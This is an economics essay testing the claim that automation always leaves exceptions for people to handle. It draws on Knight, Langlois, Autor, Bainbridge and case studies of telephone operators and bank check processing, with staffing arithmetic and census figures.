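# The track record of the argument that automation will always need people for exceptions

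## What the argument says and how to test it

Automation moves a task from people to a machine that can do it without constant human control, but it seldom moves the whole task at once. The machine stops at some cases or gets them visibly wrong, and somebody has to finish them. A case that an automated process cannot finish by itself and passes to a person is an *exception*. *Upstairs Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002) describes a bank where a check drawn on a closed account was an exception. Because exceptions keep turning up, many people have made the exceptions argument, which is the reassuring claim that automation will always leave cases that need a person, so human work in the field will last.

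The argument is at least a century old. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) granted that machinery inevitably takes over purely routine operations. But he wrote that the worker who tends a machine either makes the material uniform enough for the machine to handle or adapts its uniform output to varied uses, and that some part of this job will "practically always" require conscious judgment. Langlois (2002) gave a stronger version in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. He argued that a fast production line works only if its inputs are uniform, so firms surround it with adaptable people who handle irregularities. Since nobody can eliminate variation, firms can at most push it "up the hierarchy" to these people.

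The strongest version of the argument is that the world is more varied than any designer can foresee, so every automated process meets cases its design does not cover. Engineers fix the ones they know about, but cheaper processing brings more customers and more unusual cases. People handle the difficult cases that remain, which takes more skill than the old work and so pays better. Because the variety never runs out, there will always be work for people.

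### Four claims that travel together

The argument that automation will always need people for exceptions combines four claims that need separate evidence. The *existence* claim is that the process still needs some person, the *numbers* claim is that it needs many, the *quality* claim is that the remaining jobs are better than the old ones, and the *permanence* claim is that none of this will change. Most errors in using the argument come from proving existence, which is usually easy, and then assuming the other three.

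In 1954 the management writer Peter Drucker wrote that new technology would not make human labor superfluous, but would require "tremendous numbers of highly skilled and highly trained men" to plan, build and maintain the machines. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) quotes the passage with approval. Drucker combines three claims: that people will still be needed, that many will be needed, and that their jobs will be highly skilled. He may have been right about all three, but a plant that cannot run without one engineer is evidence for only the first.

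The number of jobs in an occupation and their quality can move in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compared two American clerical occupations that computers changed heavily between 1980 and 2018. Software took over the simpler tasks of bookkeeping and accounting clerks and left them the problem-solving. Their typical real hourly pay rose from about $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. For stock and inventory clerks, software took over the more expert tasks, such as computing prices, and left counting and shelving. Their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson argue that a job is a bundle of tasks that one worker must be able to do in full, so fewer people qualify once the easy tasks are automated, and almost anyone qualifies once the hard ones are. They concede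 a rival explanation for the accounting clerks, that higher productivity used up the demand for bookkeeping. Under either explanation, the claim that the remaining jobs are better was true of the shrinking occupation but not of the growing one.

Work on exceptions can also be badly paid. In *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri (2019) followed people who finish online tasks when software "trips up". One of them, Joan, in Houston, judges pictures that social media users have flagged as offensive and that are too hard to process automatically. After years of practice, she earns roughly $40 from these tasks in an average ten-hour day.

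### Counting the people

Whether exceptions employ many people is a matter of arithmetic. The *exception rate* is the share of all cases that become exceptions. The number of workers that exceptions require is then:

workers needed = volume × exception rate × time per exception ÷ working time per person

Suppose a firm handles 100,000 cases a day by hand at two minutes each. If each employee works 400 minutes a day, the firm needs 500 people. It then buys a machine that finishes 90 percent of the cases. The rest are awkward, so they take employees four minutes each. The invented figures below continue the example.

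| | Cases per day | Exception rate | Exceptions per day | Minutes per exception | Exception staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 4 | 100 |
| Year 5 | 500,000 | 4% | 20,000 | 4 | 200 |
| Year 10 | 600,000 | 0.5% | 3,000 | 8 | 60 |

Between year 1 and year 5 the machine improves a great deal and the exception rate falls by more than half, yet the exception staff doubles. A reporter visiting in year 5 could truthfully write that automation was creating jobs in the exceptions department, but would also have to mention that the firm once employed 500 people. By year 10 the department has shrunk to 60, even though each exception takes twice as long because only the hardest are left.

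Exception staff grows as long as the product of volume and time per exception rises by a larger factor than the exception rate falls. This is quite likely for a while, because a cheaper service attracts use, but it is hard to sustain. Volume is eventually limited by the number of letters people want to send or calls they want to make, whereas the exception rate can keep falling, from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and then to 0.01 percent.

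Uber's identity checks show that a large number of exceptions can require few staff. When a driver's selfie did not match the photograph on file, Uber's software sent both pictures to an online worker, who had a short time to decide whether they showed the same person. Gray and Suri put this at one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or roughly 13,000 a day. If each comparison took a full minute, which is probably generous, the work would fill the day of about 33 people. Uber also paid for a second person to review the result, and another minute for each review would bring the total to about 65 people. The same numbers imply about 1.3 million pickups a day, all of which had a driver.

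The formula covers exceptions only. People usually keep other duties after automation, such as checking the machine's ordinary output, talking to customers and answering to a regulator. These duties and the exceptions together make up the *residual work*. The distinction matters because checking does not shrink as the machine improves. If the law or a cautious employer requires a person to look at every case, 100 percent of cases take up someone's time.

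### Rules, and what nobody can put into rules

The best-known economic argument for expecting exceptions starts with what a computer does. In their 2003 paper, Autor, Levy and Murnane call a task *routine* if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. A conventional computer does what its program specifies, and a programmer can specify only what somebody can state. But people do many things without being able to explain how. The economists quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell" and added that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar can replace a driver's skill. Such knowledge is *tacit*, and tasks that depend on it are nonroutine. Their two everyday examples were driving a car through city traffic and deciphering the scrawl on a personal check.

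They tested the idea on American job descriptions and census data from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, workers spent less of their effort on routine tasks and more on nonroutine analysis and dealing with people, and the change was concentrated in the industries that computerized fastest. In the 1960s, before computers spread, the shifts had been small and statistically insignificant. This is good evidence that computers took the rule-bound work first, but it gives little indication of where they would stop.

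This account combines two different obstacles. The first is tacit skill, which is needed even in common cases. Every check carries handwriting, for example, so a program that can't read it fails constantly. The second is unforeseen cases, which arise only now and then, when something happens that the programmer never thought of and the computer reaches what Autor and colleagues, in the bank study, call a "dead-end". A machine that acquires the tacit skill gets past the everyday failures but may still reach dead-ends. Progress on tacit skill can therefore sharply reduce the exception rate without refuting the claim that exceptions will always exist.

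The 2003 paper made more qualified claims than many who later cited it. It says that tasks needing flexibility and creativity do not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers, and that the need for explicit instructions is a constraint "at present". One footnote describes neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, as a technology under development that had so far played little role. Another points out that a machine need not copy everything a person did. Cash machines replaced much of a bank teller's work although they could neither verify a signature nor chat while counting out the money. A third takes from Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, the point that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility. Langlois illustrates this with the American West, where explorers crossed rough country on foot, using the most adaptable machinery available,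 while railroad companies laid track instead of building a locomotive that could climb.

Each footnote describes a way for exceptions to disappear without anyone writing down the tacit rule. Neural networks have since moved from the footnotes to the main discussion. *LAIbor Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Autor (2026), uses Polanyi's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge to distinguish artificial intelligence from traditional computing. The routine-task thesis still describes programs that people write rule by rule well, but it no longer gives good reason to think that exceptions will always need people, because machines can learn skills from examples that nobody can spell out.

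Simon argued that people would keep some tasks even if machines were better at all of them. In 1960 he supposed that computers might become a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Firms would then employ fewer bookkeepers per thousand workers and more stenographers, even though the computer outperformed both. People would do the tasks at which they were least far behind, which is their comparative advantage. Langlois concluded that machines would remain "idiots-savants" for economic reasons, since narrow machines would still be the ones worth building. That was a sensible prediction in 2002, but it is much weaker now that the same model translates, writes software and answers customers. Comparative advantage also determines only which tasks people do, not what those tasks pay. Economists' models of bottleneck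 tasks, which limit total output because other tasks cannot make up for them, are more useful for understanding pay.

### What designers leave over

Engineers and psychologists in human factors, the study of people at work with machines, also reached the exceptions argument when they asked how designers decide what to automate. They found that designers often automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, without deciding what people should do. This is called the *left-over principle*. The engineering blog Kitchen Soap traces the habit to Alphonse Chapanis, a pioneer of the field, whose advice was to "mechanize everything that can be mechanized". Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, whom the blog quotes at length, observed that two kinds of work are left over. Some jobs are too trivial or infrequent to be worth a machine, like sweeping the floor or loading a conveyor belt. Others are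 too complex, rare or irregular to automate, including some the designers never imagined.

The exceptions argument usually has the second heap in mind when it promises better jobs, and forgets the broom.

An alternative was to assign people and machines the tasks each does best. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues, writing about air traffic control, listed the abilities in which people surpassed "present-day machines". The list included judgment, improvisation and storing very large amounts of information for long periods.

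*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how the left-over principle affects people. It is mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) takes from it the idea of an irony as a solution that makes its problem bigger. Bainbridge describes how designers regard the operator as unreliable and try to design the operator out, but then leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge explains why people are badly placed to do either.

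The skill needed to take over from an automatic controller fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become a novice again. The expert also lacks a feel for what the process is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, but someone called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. The alarm also means that something is already wrong, so taking over requires more skill than usual.

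Watching the system is no easier, since laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called the operator's job "an impossible task" because the plant installed the computer to make better decisions than the operator, who therefore cannot check those decisions in real time.

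Bainbridge suspected that the plants of 1983 relied on skills their operators had gained by running them by hand, experience the next generation would not have. A recent reply to Autor in *The AI Expertise Paradox* (Issues in Science and Technology) raises the same concern about scientists, doctors and judges. If AI does the routine tasks on which they once learned, people may have no way to develop the expert judgment they are still supposed to provide. Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for part of every shift or practice on simulators, although no simulator can rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

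All this supports the claim that people will still be needed for exceptions, but weakens the claim that their jobs will be good. Bainbridge thought the job of an operator who had lost the skill was one of the worst kinds, "very boring but very responsible". How far this applies depends on how often exceptions occur and how quickly they must be handled. She noted that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice, and that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The ironies she described are most serious where exceptions are rare and urgent, as in a cockpit. A clerk with a steady queue of doubtful checks is in a far better position.

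Bainbridge also wrote, "There will always be a substantial human involvement with automated systems". She gave two examples of why. Automating some operations costs more than the product justifies, and the public will not accept dangerous systems with no human in them. These reasons concern economics and public opinion rather than what machines can do. Costs fall and public tolerance changes, so her reasons don't support "always". Some exceptions also don't need to reach a person. She wrote that where stopping is simple and inexpensive, the straightforward solution is for the system to shut itself down.

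### Seven cases and their bias

Telephone switching, check processing, mail address reading, chess, translation, radiology and driving are useful tests of the four claims. In each field, people forecast what machines would leave for humans to do, and enough has happened since to check at least part of the forecast. Testing the claims means finding out which of them people were making in each field, and how and why the volume, the exception rate and the time per exception changed.

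The sample of famous automation cases is biased because they are famous largely for somebody's mistaken prediction. An engineer who correctly predicted that a new machine would need two attendants left no story to retell. The errors that do get retold include both overestimates and underestimates of what machines could do. Simon, who was careful about comparative advantage, also forecast in 1960 that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organization in "much less than twenty-five years", but they still could not by 1985. A count of cases for and against the exceptions argument would therefore reflect which stories people enjoy more than how often the argument holds.

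The list is also biased against the argument, because all seven are tasks on which machines made real progress. Tasks that no one has managed to automate never had staff assigned to the exceptions, so they are missing from the list. Their absence makes machines look more capable than they are. Some of the seven cases are also still under way. If a field has kept its people for thirty years, that shows the work can last that long, but not that it is permanent.

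## Telephone switching

In the early decades of the telephone, a caller picked up the handset, which lit a small lamp on a switchboard at the local exchange, and an operator asked for the number and joined the two lines with a cord. Machines eventually took over joining the lines, or call switching, but this was only part of an operator's job.

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes the division of labor in a large American exchange. An "A" operator watched for the lamps, took each caller's request and usually passed it to a "B" operator, who rang the other party. At busy times an A operator might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000. The A operator also monitored the call, timed it and wrote the ticket the company used to bill the caller. Information operators looked up numbers for people who had only a name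 or an address, and long-distance operators built connections through several exchanges. "Intercept" operators handled calls that failed because of a bad number, a lost connection or trouble on the line.

In those early decades the companies saw their business more as a personal service than a utility. *Goodbye, operator* (2019), an article in the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's magazine *Econ Focus*, describes operators who knew their 50 to 100 assigned customers by name. If someone didn't answer, the operator might try to find them around town, or take a message and ring again later. Operators also made wake-up calls and gave out the weather and sports scores. In an emergency, a customer only had to lift the handset and the operator would send for the police or a doctor.

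### The Bell companies' case for operators

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. According to industry lore, the local operator was married to a rival undertaker and steered Strowger's customers to her husband. The first automatic exchange, which used an early version of his switch, opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. In the version that later came into general use, each turn of a dial sent electrical pulses down the line. These pulses moved a series of selectors at the exchange until they reached the line the caller wanted. Strowger offered his technology to the Bell System, the group of regional telephone companies under AT&T, but Bell did not reply.

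According to Econ Focus, Bell's managers kept human operators because they believed that operators' natural flexibility and intelligence let them give a level of service and attention no automatic system could match. They also objected that an "automatic" exchange merely moved work to the customers, who had to dial for themselves.

Bell's use of the exceptions argument is more credible than usual because Bell paid the operators' wages and stood to save them. The argument also described Strowger's machine fairly, since a caller could tell an operator that she had lost the number or that the house was on fire, but could send a switch only digits. Its weakness was that Bell compared the switch with everything an operator could do, when most calls needed only someone to join two lines. Operators also made mistakes, and customers blamed them for wrong numbers and missed calls. Thousands of independent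 telephone companies had started after Bell's patents expired in 1894, and they promoted automatic service as cheaper, more private and free of operators' errors. Still, in 1910 only about 300,000 of more than 11 million American subscribers had it, mostly in small towns and rural areas.

### From the first trials to the last exchange

AT&T's trials of automatic equipment in the early 1900s failed. According to an internal company history that Feigenbaum and Gross quote, the systems "did not permit any material savings or better service than manual". From 1907 on, AT&T's engineers ran laboratory tests and cost comparisons almost continuously, and they needed another decade to develop equipment that matched human operators on speed and errors. In 1917 AT&T began advising its regional companies to install automatic switching for local calls in large cities with several exchanges. The engineering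 department expected this to cut the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 percent.

Norfolk, Virginia, got the first AT&T dial telephones in November 1919. Econ Focus dates Bell's first fully automated office to December 1921, so the two dates may refer to different degrees of automation. Dial service reached 32 percent of the Bell System's telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, which had about 2,000 residents, switched to dial at midnight on June 4, 1978.

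AT&T changed its mind because manual switching became harder as the network grew. A network of Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers make more than a billion. As subscribers were added, operators had to reach more switchboard positions and learn more exchange names, and more calls had to go through several operators. AT&T hired almost entirely young, white, American-born women as operators, and according to a 1930 account, it would soon need most of those living in the cities if growth continued at the same rate. Operators could still do things that no switch could, but it was no longer practical for the company to have them handle ordinary calls.

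Econ Focus gives more weight to wages, which rose steeply during and after the First World War. Feigenbaum and Gross find no sign that cities with a tighter market for young women's labor changed over earlier, while population explains a great deal. Both explanations could be right, because a nationwide wage rise could have determined when AT&T started without showing up in a comparison between cities.

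### Why it took ninety years

In 1915, Bell exchanges still used operators, 26 years after the invention of the automatic switch that was supposed to replace them. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to two causes other than a need for human judgment, though a visitor at the time could reasonably have thought the work required it.

One was that call switching touched nearly everything else the company did. Telephone sets, numbering, directories, billing, staffing and the rates that regulators approved all assumed an operator at the center. They express the difficulty in a small model. A firm carries out several activities, each of which needs a task of its own and one task that all of them share, such as switching. Automating either task lowers the cost of an activity by α/2, and the activity also costs β less when both of its tasks use the same technology, whether manual or automatic.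 The cost per activity is then:

- 1 − β if everything is manual
- 1 − α/2 if only the shared task is automatic
- 1 − α − β if everything is automatic

Automating the shared task alone can save money only if α/2 is larger than β. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.15, the manual firm pays 0.85 per activity, and the firm that automates only its switching pays 0.90, even though the switch is cheaper than the operators it replaces. The firm that automates everything pays 0.65, but it must buy and install new equipment for every task, which may cost more than it saves. The model is an illustration and does not by itself prove anything about AT&T, but it fits the historical record well. The company worked out dozens of separate changes before and during the conversion.

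Feigenbaum and Gross reject a rival explanation, which is close to the exceptions argument, that operators' other duties held back automation because the machine could not do them. These duties included monitoring calls and writing billing tickets. They reject it because the company gave those duties to other workers when an exchange changed over. The numbers of clerks and mechanics in the industry both grew after a city's conversion.

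The other cause was that automatic switching paid badly in small places. If the cost of manual service grows with the number of possible connections, so does the saving from a machine. An exchange with 10,000 subscribers then saves about a hundred times as much as one with 1,000. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least some dial service, compared with 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent of the rest. More than two-fifths of Americans still lived in rural areas. So the operators on Santa Catalina kept their jobs until 1978 because the island had too few calls to pay for a machine, and the difficulty of the calls had little to do with it. (The independents had gone to small towns first for a different reason: a switch could work at night, when an operator would have had almost nothing to do.)

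On his blog, Conversable Economist, the economist Timothy Taylor wonders in *Telephone operators the elimination of a job* (2024) whether AT&T, a monopoly, would have automated faster with competitors. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulators let AT&T earn a return on its capital, which if anything rewarded it for buying equipment, and that automation took about as long in Britain (1912 to 1976) and Australia (1912 to 1991), where state postal services ran the telephones. They concede that nobody can observe what a competitive American industry would have done.

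### Letters on the dial

One of the changes shows how a company can eliminate an exception without building a machine to handle it. In a city with several exchanges, a subscriber's number consisted of the exchange's name and four digits. The caller spoke the name, and the operator knew where to send the call. A dial with ten numbered holes cannot transmit a name, so if AT&T had simply added dials to the existing system, every call to another exchange would have become an exception, with a person still needed to hear the name and choose the route.

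No machine of the time could recognize spoken names, and numbering every exchange would have required callers to learn a new set of numbers for the whole city. AT&T instead printed letters next to the digits on the dial and had callers dial the first three letters of the exchange. For the Main exchange, a caller dialed M, A and I, which share holes with 6, 2 and 4, and then the four digits. Callers could still remember exchanges by name, while the switch received seven digits. Feigenbaum and Gross describe this as one of the most important and least obvious changes, and suspect that dial service might not have been feasible without it.

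Part of the work of interpreting a name was built into the design of the dial and the new directories, and callers did the rest, as Bell's managers had predicted. The managers had not foreseen that customers would put up with this. Some were upset at first, and AT&T had to make allowances for those who refused to dial. But the company taught the public through newspaper and radio announcements, film trailers and in-person demonstrations, and dialing soon became routine.

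Bell had defended operators on the grounds that a switch could not do what an operator did. Switches remained unable to handle spoken names for decades, but this stopped mattering because spoken names no longer reached the exchange. The railroad companies in Langlois's account had done much the same by laying track. Whether a case is an exception depends on both the machine and the system around it, and a company with enough at stake can change that system.

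Redesign has limits. Preparing a single exchange took two to three years and required new telephones, numbers and directories for every subscriber. Redesign also created new exceptions, since callers misdialed and equipment failed, and AT&T had to plan for both. Callers who didn't know the number still needed the information operator, because the letters on the dial didn't help them.

### What happened to the operators

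The regional companies converted one city at a time, so similar towns got dial service at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, in March 1939. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used these differences in timing to measure how the change affected workers. They searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date each city's cutover, when workers disconnected the manual switchboard and connected the automatic equipment. They then used census records from 1910 to 1940 to compare about 2,850 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had a cutover by 1940.

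After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. In their earlier study, the two economists estimate that the number of operators of all ages fell by nearly 50 percent. That is less than the 70 to 80 percent the engineers had forecast, but their forecast was for large cities and these were small. The exchanges still needed people for long-distance calls, information and emergencies.

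Following individual operators was harder, because most women changed their surname when they married, which made them hard to match from one census to the next. To link the records, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had posted on FamilySearch. They traced about 27,500 operators over ten years and compared those whose city had a cutover in that time with those whose city did not. They also compared both groups with similar working women from the same neighborhoods.

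Ten years later, operators from cities with a cutover were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators at a telephone company, about a third below the usual rate of staying. Most would have left anyway, since turnover was as high as 40 percent a year. The loss was worst for women who had been 26 or older, many of whom had made a career of the work. They were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among women of all ages who were still working, a cutover raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points.

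Very few displaced operators moved into the work that remained. A cutover raised an operator's chance of having a different job in the telephone industry by about 1 percentage point, and it made no clear difference to her chance of running a private switchboard for another business. A 1933 government survey that Feigenbaum and Gross cite found a similar pattern among only 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again, some of them in other towns, and 33 had found jobs with other employers. Many had been out of work for a time and now earned less.

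Younger women who had not yet started work did much better. In cities with a cutover, the next cohorts of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 were as likely to have a job as similar women in cities without one. Operators' share of this group's jobs fell by about 1.5 percentage points, while typists' and secretaries' share rose by 0.5 points and restaurant workers' share by 0.8. Much of the new secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries in that city before.

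This result is good evidence, with some reservations, that a city can absorb the loss of a large occupation. The estimate is too imprecise to firmly rule out a fall in employment as large as the number of operator jobs lost. The wage data are thin and consistent with a change of 10 percent in either direction. Employment did fall after a cutover in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest. Operators also held only about 2 percent of young women's jobs at any one time, and they came from a group with better alternatives than most, since AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940.

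Even if the finding is correct, it gives little support to the exceptions argument. The young women who would once have joined the telephone company found work because offices and restaurants hired them, and hardly at all because the automatic exchanges left difficult calls for them to handle.

### The four claims

The claim that many people would still be needed looked right for a long time. The census figures that Feigenbaum and Gross compiled show operators in the telephone industry becoming more numerous while the first third of the system changed over:

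| Year | Bell telephones with dial service | Operators in the telephone industry | Operators at private switchboards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | None | 73,000 | 2,400 |
| 1920 | First offices only | 134,600 | 5,700 |
| 1930 | 32% | 182,000 | 22,800 |
| 1940 | 60% | 152,700 | 41,200 |

The staffing formula explains this, because calls multiplied faster than automatic switching reduced the share that needed an operator. The number of operators dipped in the 1930s, then rose again. Econ Focus, which counts operators somewhat differently, puts it at about 342,000 around the middle of the century, three decades after Norfolk. Conversable Economist adds perhaps another million at switchboards in offices, hotels and factories in 1950. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 41,200 of 1940, unless it includes everyone who operated a switchboard alongside other duties.

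The number then fell to below 250,000 in 1960 and about 40,000 in 1984. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which uses another slightly different definition, counted 46,420 telephone operators across all industries in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and 29,290 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*. Its estimate for 2023 was 4,600. For the telecommunications industry itself, BLS's *Telecommunications* lists only 270 operators in 2025, out of about 565,000 employees.

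The quality claim held up better, at least for a while. White, American-born women aged 16 to 25 made up 68.5 percent of the telephone industry's operators in 1920 and 27.8 percent in 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross take the shift toward older women as a sign that the remaining calls needed more experience. Autor and Thompson found a similar pattern among bookkeepers, whose work became more expert as their numbers fell. But nobody has shown that the remaining operators' pay rose to match. In 2025 the median operator in telecommunications earned $22.58 an hour, slightly less than customer service representatives in the same industry and far less than line installers and repairers, who earned $39.35. The technician jobs that automatic switching created went mostly to men.

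In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker, quoted in Econ Focus, thought that the decline in the number of operators might be nearly over. Operators by then handled credit card calls, conference calls, directory inquiries and long-distance calls from telephone booths, and she judged that "in the foreseeable future no machines will be devised" to handle such variety. The Bell System installed its first permanent electronic switching system the next year, and within two decades the number of operators had fallen by more than four-fifths from its 1960 level. Baker had reasoned from what the machines of her day could not do, as Bell's managers had sixty years earlier. She also assumed that people would keep making the same kinds of calls, but few people now call from a booth, and even fewer ask an operator to charge the call.

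The claim that some exceptions would still need people has held up. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* says telephone operators still look up numbers, handle special billing requests, give refunds for misdialed calls and bad connections, and take some emergency calls. Apart from the refunds, an operator of 1917 would have recognized nearly every item. Bell's managers were right about which tasks would be hard to automate, but they could have inferred almost nothing from that about how many people would be doing them a century later.

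Other parts of the old job have moved to other occupations. BLS counts switchboard operators, who route calls within an organization or work for an answering service, separately from telephone operators. Their number has also fallen, from 226,890 in 2002 to 43,830 in more recent BLS figures. Customers with a faulty line or a disputed bill now call a customer service representative, and the telecommunications industry employed 46,240 of these in 2025. Emergency calls now go to dedicated centers, where a person still answers. This is the one part of the operator's work where Bell's old case for flexibility and intelligence still applies almost unchanged, because the caller may be frightened or unable to say where they are, and a mistake can be fatal.

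## Check processing in banks

Autor and colleagues studied one of the 20 largest banks in the United States, which they call by the pseudonym Cabot Bank. Clerks on the ground floor processed ordinary deposits, while about 3 percent of checks needed individual attention and went upstairs to an exceptions department. Managers kept staffing and pay records for both floors, so we can count the people who worked on exceptions separately from everyone else, which isn't possible with the telephone records.

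When a customer deposits checks, the bank records each amount, confirms that the amounts add up to the total on the deposit slip, and credits the account. It then subtracts the money from the check writer's account, if the writer is also its customer, or sends the check to the writer's bank for payment. The process goes wrong if the writer's account is closed or holds too little money, if the writer has asked the bank to stop payment, or if the check is a forgery. Checks for large amounts also went upstairs, because someone had to compare the signatures.

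### Magnetic ink

In the middle of the twentieth century, clerks still processed checks by hand with the help of adding machines. Bank of America began using magnetic ink in the 1950s. Autor and colleagues say the early 1950s, which is probably a few years too soon for everyday use, since the industry was still settling on a standard later in the decade. Banks printed their own number and the customer's account number along the bottom of every check in ink that a machine could read. Machines from IBM, General Electric and others then sorted the checks by bank and account. They didn't need to read handwriting to do this, because the banks had changed what reached the machine, as AT&T had with its lettered dials.

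The magnetic ink on a check held only what the bank knew when it printed the checkbook. The customer wrote in the amount later, so a person had to read it. At Cabot, proof machine operators did this. If a store sent in several hundred checks, the operator pulled out the staples and paper clips, turned all the checks the same way, and keyed in each amount so that the machine could read it. The operator then compared the sum with the deposit slip. If the two didn't match, the operator looked for the cause, such as a typing error, a mistake by the store or a lost check. When a check was too damaged for the machine to read the magnetic line, another worker typed the numbers onto a strip of paper and stuck it to the bottom.

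Long-time employees told the economists that this arrangement had hardly changed for decades. Meanwhile the bank grew by buying other banks, and the number of checks it handled each night rose from about 1 million in 1988 to 2.8 million in 1998.

### Downstairs

In 1994 Cabot installed high-speed cameras that photographed both sides of each check, along with software to read the amounts. By 1999 the software read about 57 percent of the photographed checks. The other 43 percent went to people called high-speed keyers, who read the amount in figures and typed it in. If the figures were illegible, the image went to a slower colleague, who compared them with the amount in words.

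The bank used the word "exception" only for checks that went upstairs, but the machine also passed a check to a person when the software could not read the amount. The bank partly chose how often this happened, because the software could accept doubtful readings and make more mistakes, or reject them and send more checks to the keyers. Mistakes were expensive to correct later, so the bank set the software to minimize the total cost of processing. An exception rate of 43 percent therefore reflects the cost of errors and keyers as well as how well the software could read.

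Very few people handled these unread amounts. In 1998 the department employed 15 keyers for every million checks, or about 42 in all. If 43 percent of 2.8 million checks reached them, they typed about 1.2 million amounts a night, or some 29,000 each. That is about one a second for an eight-hour shift, a pace that suggests some checks did not go through the new system. But even at half that number, each exception took only a second or two, so about 42 people could handle hundreds of thousands of them a night.

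One bank official made the exceptions argument to Autor and colleagues, saying, "There is always a demand for good keyers." The economists wrote that "always" was too strong, because the software was improving and the number of keyers per million checks had already declined.

The department went from 67 workers per million checks to 53, but it didn't lay anyone off. Check volume nearly tripled, so its staff grew from 67 to 148. The proof machine operator's job disappeared, however. Once clerks could all see the same image at once, the work became easy to divide, and the equipment vendor supplied a standard plan for doing so. Of every 53 workers, 16 removed staples and turned checks the right way round, 15 keyed amounts and 22 tracked down deposits that did not balance.

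Pay varied more once the work was split into separate jobs. In 1998 dollars, proof machine operators had earned $10.03 an hour. The people who traced errors, most of them former operators with 36 hours of classroom training, earned $11.00. The best keyers made $13.50 with bonuses for speed and accuracy, which the computer now measured. The people who removed staples, almost a third of the department, earned $9.51 for work that nearly any adult could do without training but that no machine could do.

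### Upstairs

Before 1994 the exceptions department divided its work by type of exception. One group verified signatures, another dealt with stop-payment orders, and most of the rest handled overdrafts, which are checks for more than the account holds. A signature clerk found the customer's card in a file, compared it with the check, and filled in a form if something looked wrong. The check might then go through three or four levels before reaching someone with the authority to decide. Clerks spent much of the day looking for particular checks in large boxes of paper. One manager recalled that people "checked their brains at the door." Most jobs were quick to learn, and 30 percent of the staff left every year.

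Dividing exceptions among clerks by type created extra work. Some customers who were short of cash would write several checks and then order the bank to stop payment on them. One such check could be an overdraft, a stopped payment and a signature case, so three clerks would each look for the same piece of paper. The bank might wrongly charge the customer two fees, and a branch that called to sort it out found no one who understood the whole case.

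The vice president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs." Managers asked the clerks what irritated them about their jobs, and the clerks thought the bank should divide the work by customer, with one person dealing with every exception on a given set of accounts. Each clerk took 80 hours of training to learn the other types of exception. The department began this change while it was still working on paper, before it had check images.

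Before the reorganization, 650 people handled 65,000 exceptions a day. By the end of 1995, 530 people handled the same load, which surprised the managers. The bank then introduced the images, and by the end of 1996 the work took 470 people. Autor and colleagues therefore estimate that two-thirds of the gain came from reorganization, which saved 120 jobs, while the new technology saved 60.

That split probably gives the technology too little credit. The reorganization came before the images, so it was credited with removing some of the searching for paper that the images would have removed anyway. The managers also designed the new system with the images in mind. When the economists asked why the bank had not reorganized in the 1980s, managers said that they had been busy absorbing other banks. The economists suspect that the case for reorganizing may have become compelling only when the images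 promised to add to the savings. Still, each clerk in 1995 was handling almost a quarter more exceptions without a new machine.

The table compares the two floors. If 65,000 exceptions were 3 percent of all checks, the bank was processing about 2.2 million checks a day. The last row shows how many people downstairs that volume would have required.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions staff for 65,000 exceptions a day | 650 | 470 |
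| Exceptions per worker per day | 100 | 138 |
| Deposit staff per million checks | 67 | 53 |
| Checks per deposit worker per day | 14,900 | 18,900 |
| Deposit staff for 2.2 million checks | about 145 | about 115 |

Handling the 3 percent of checks that went wrong took more than four times as many people as the routine processing of all checks. This is very strong evidence that exceptions can keep many people in work. But it took only about 42 people to handle the 1.2 million amounts that the software could not read.

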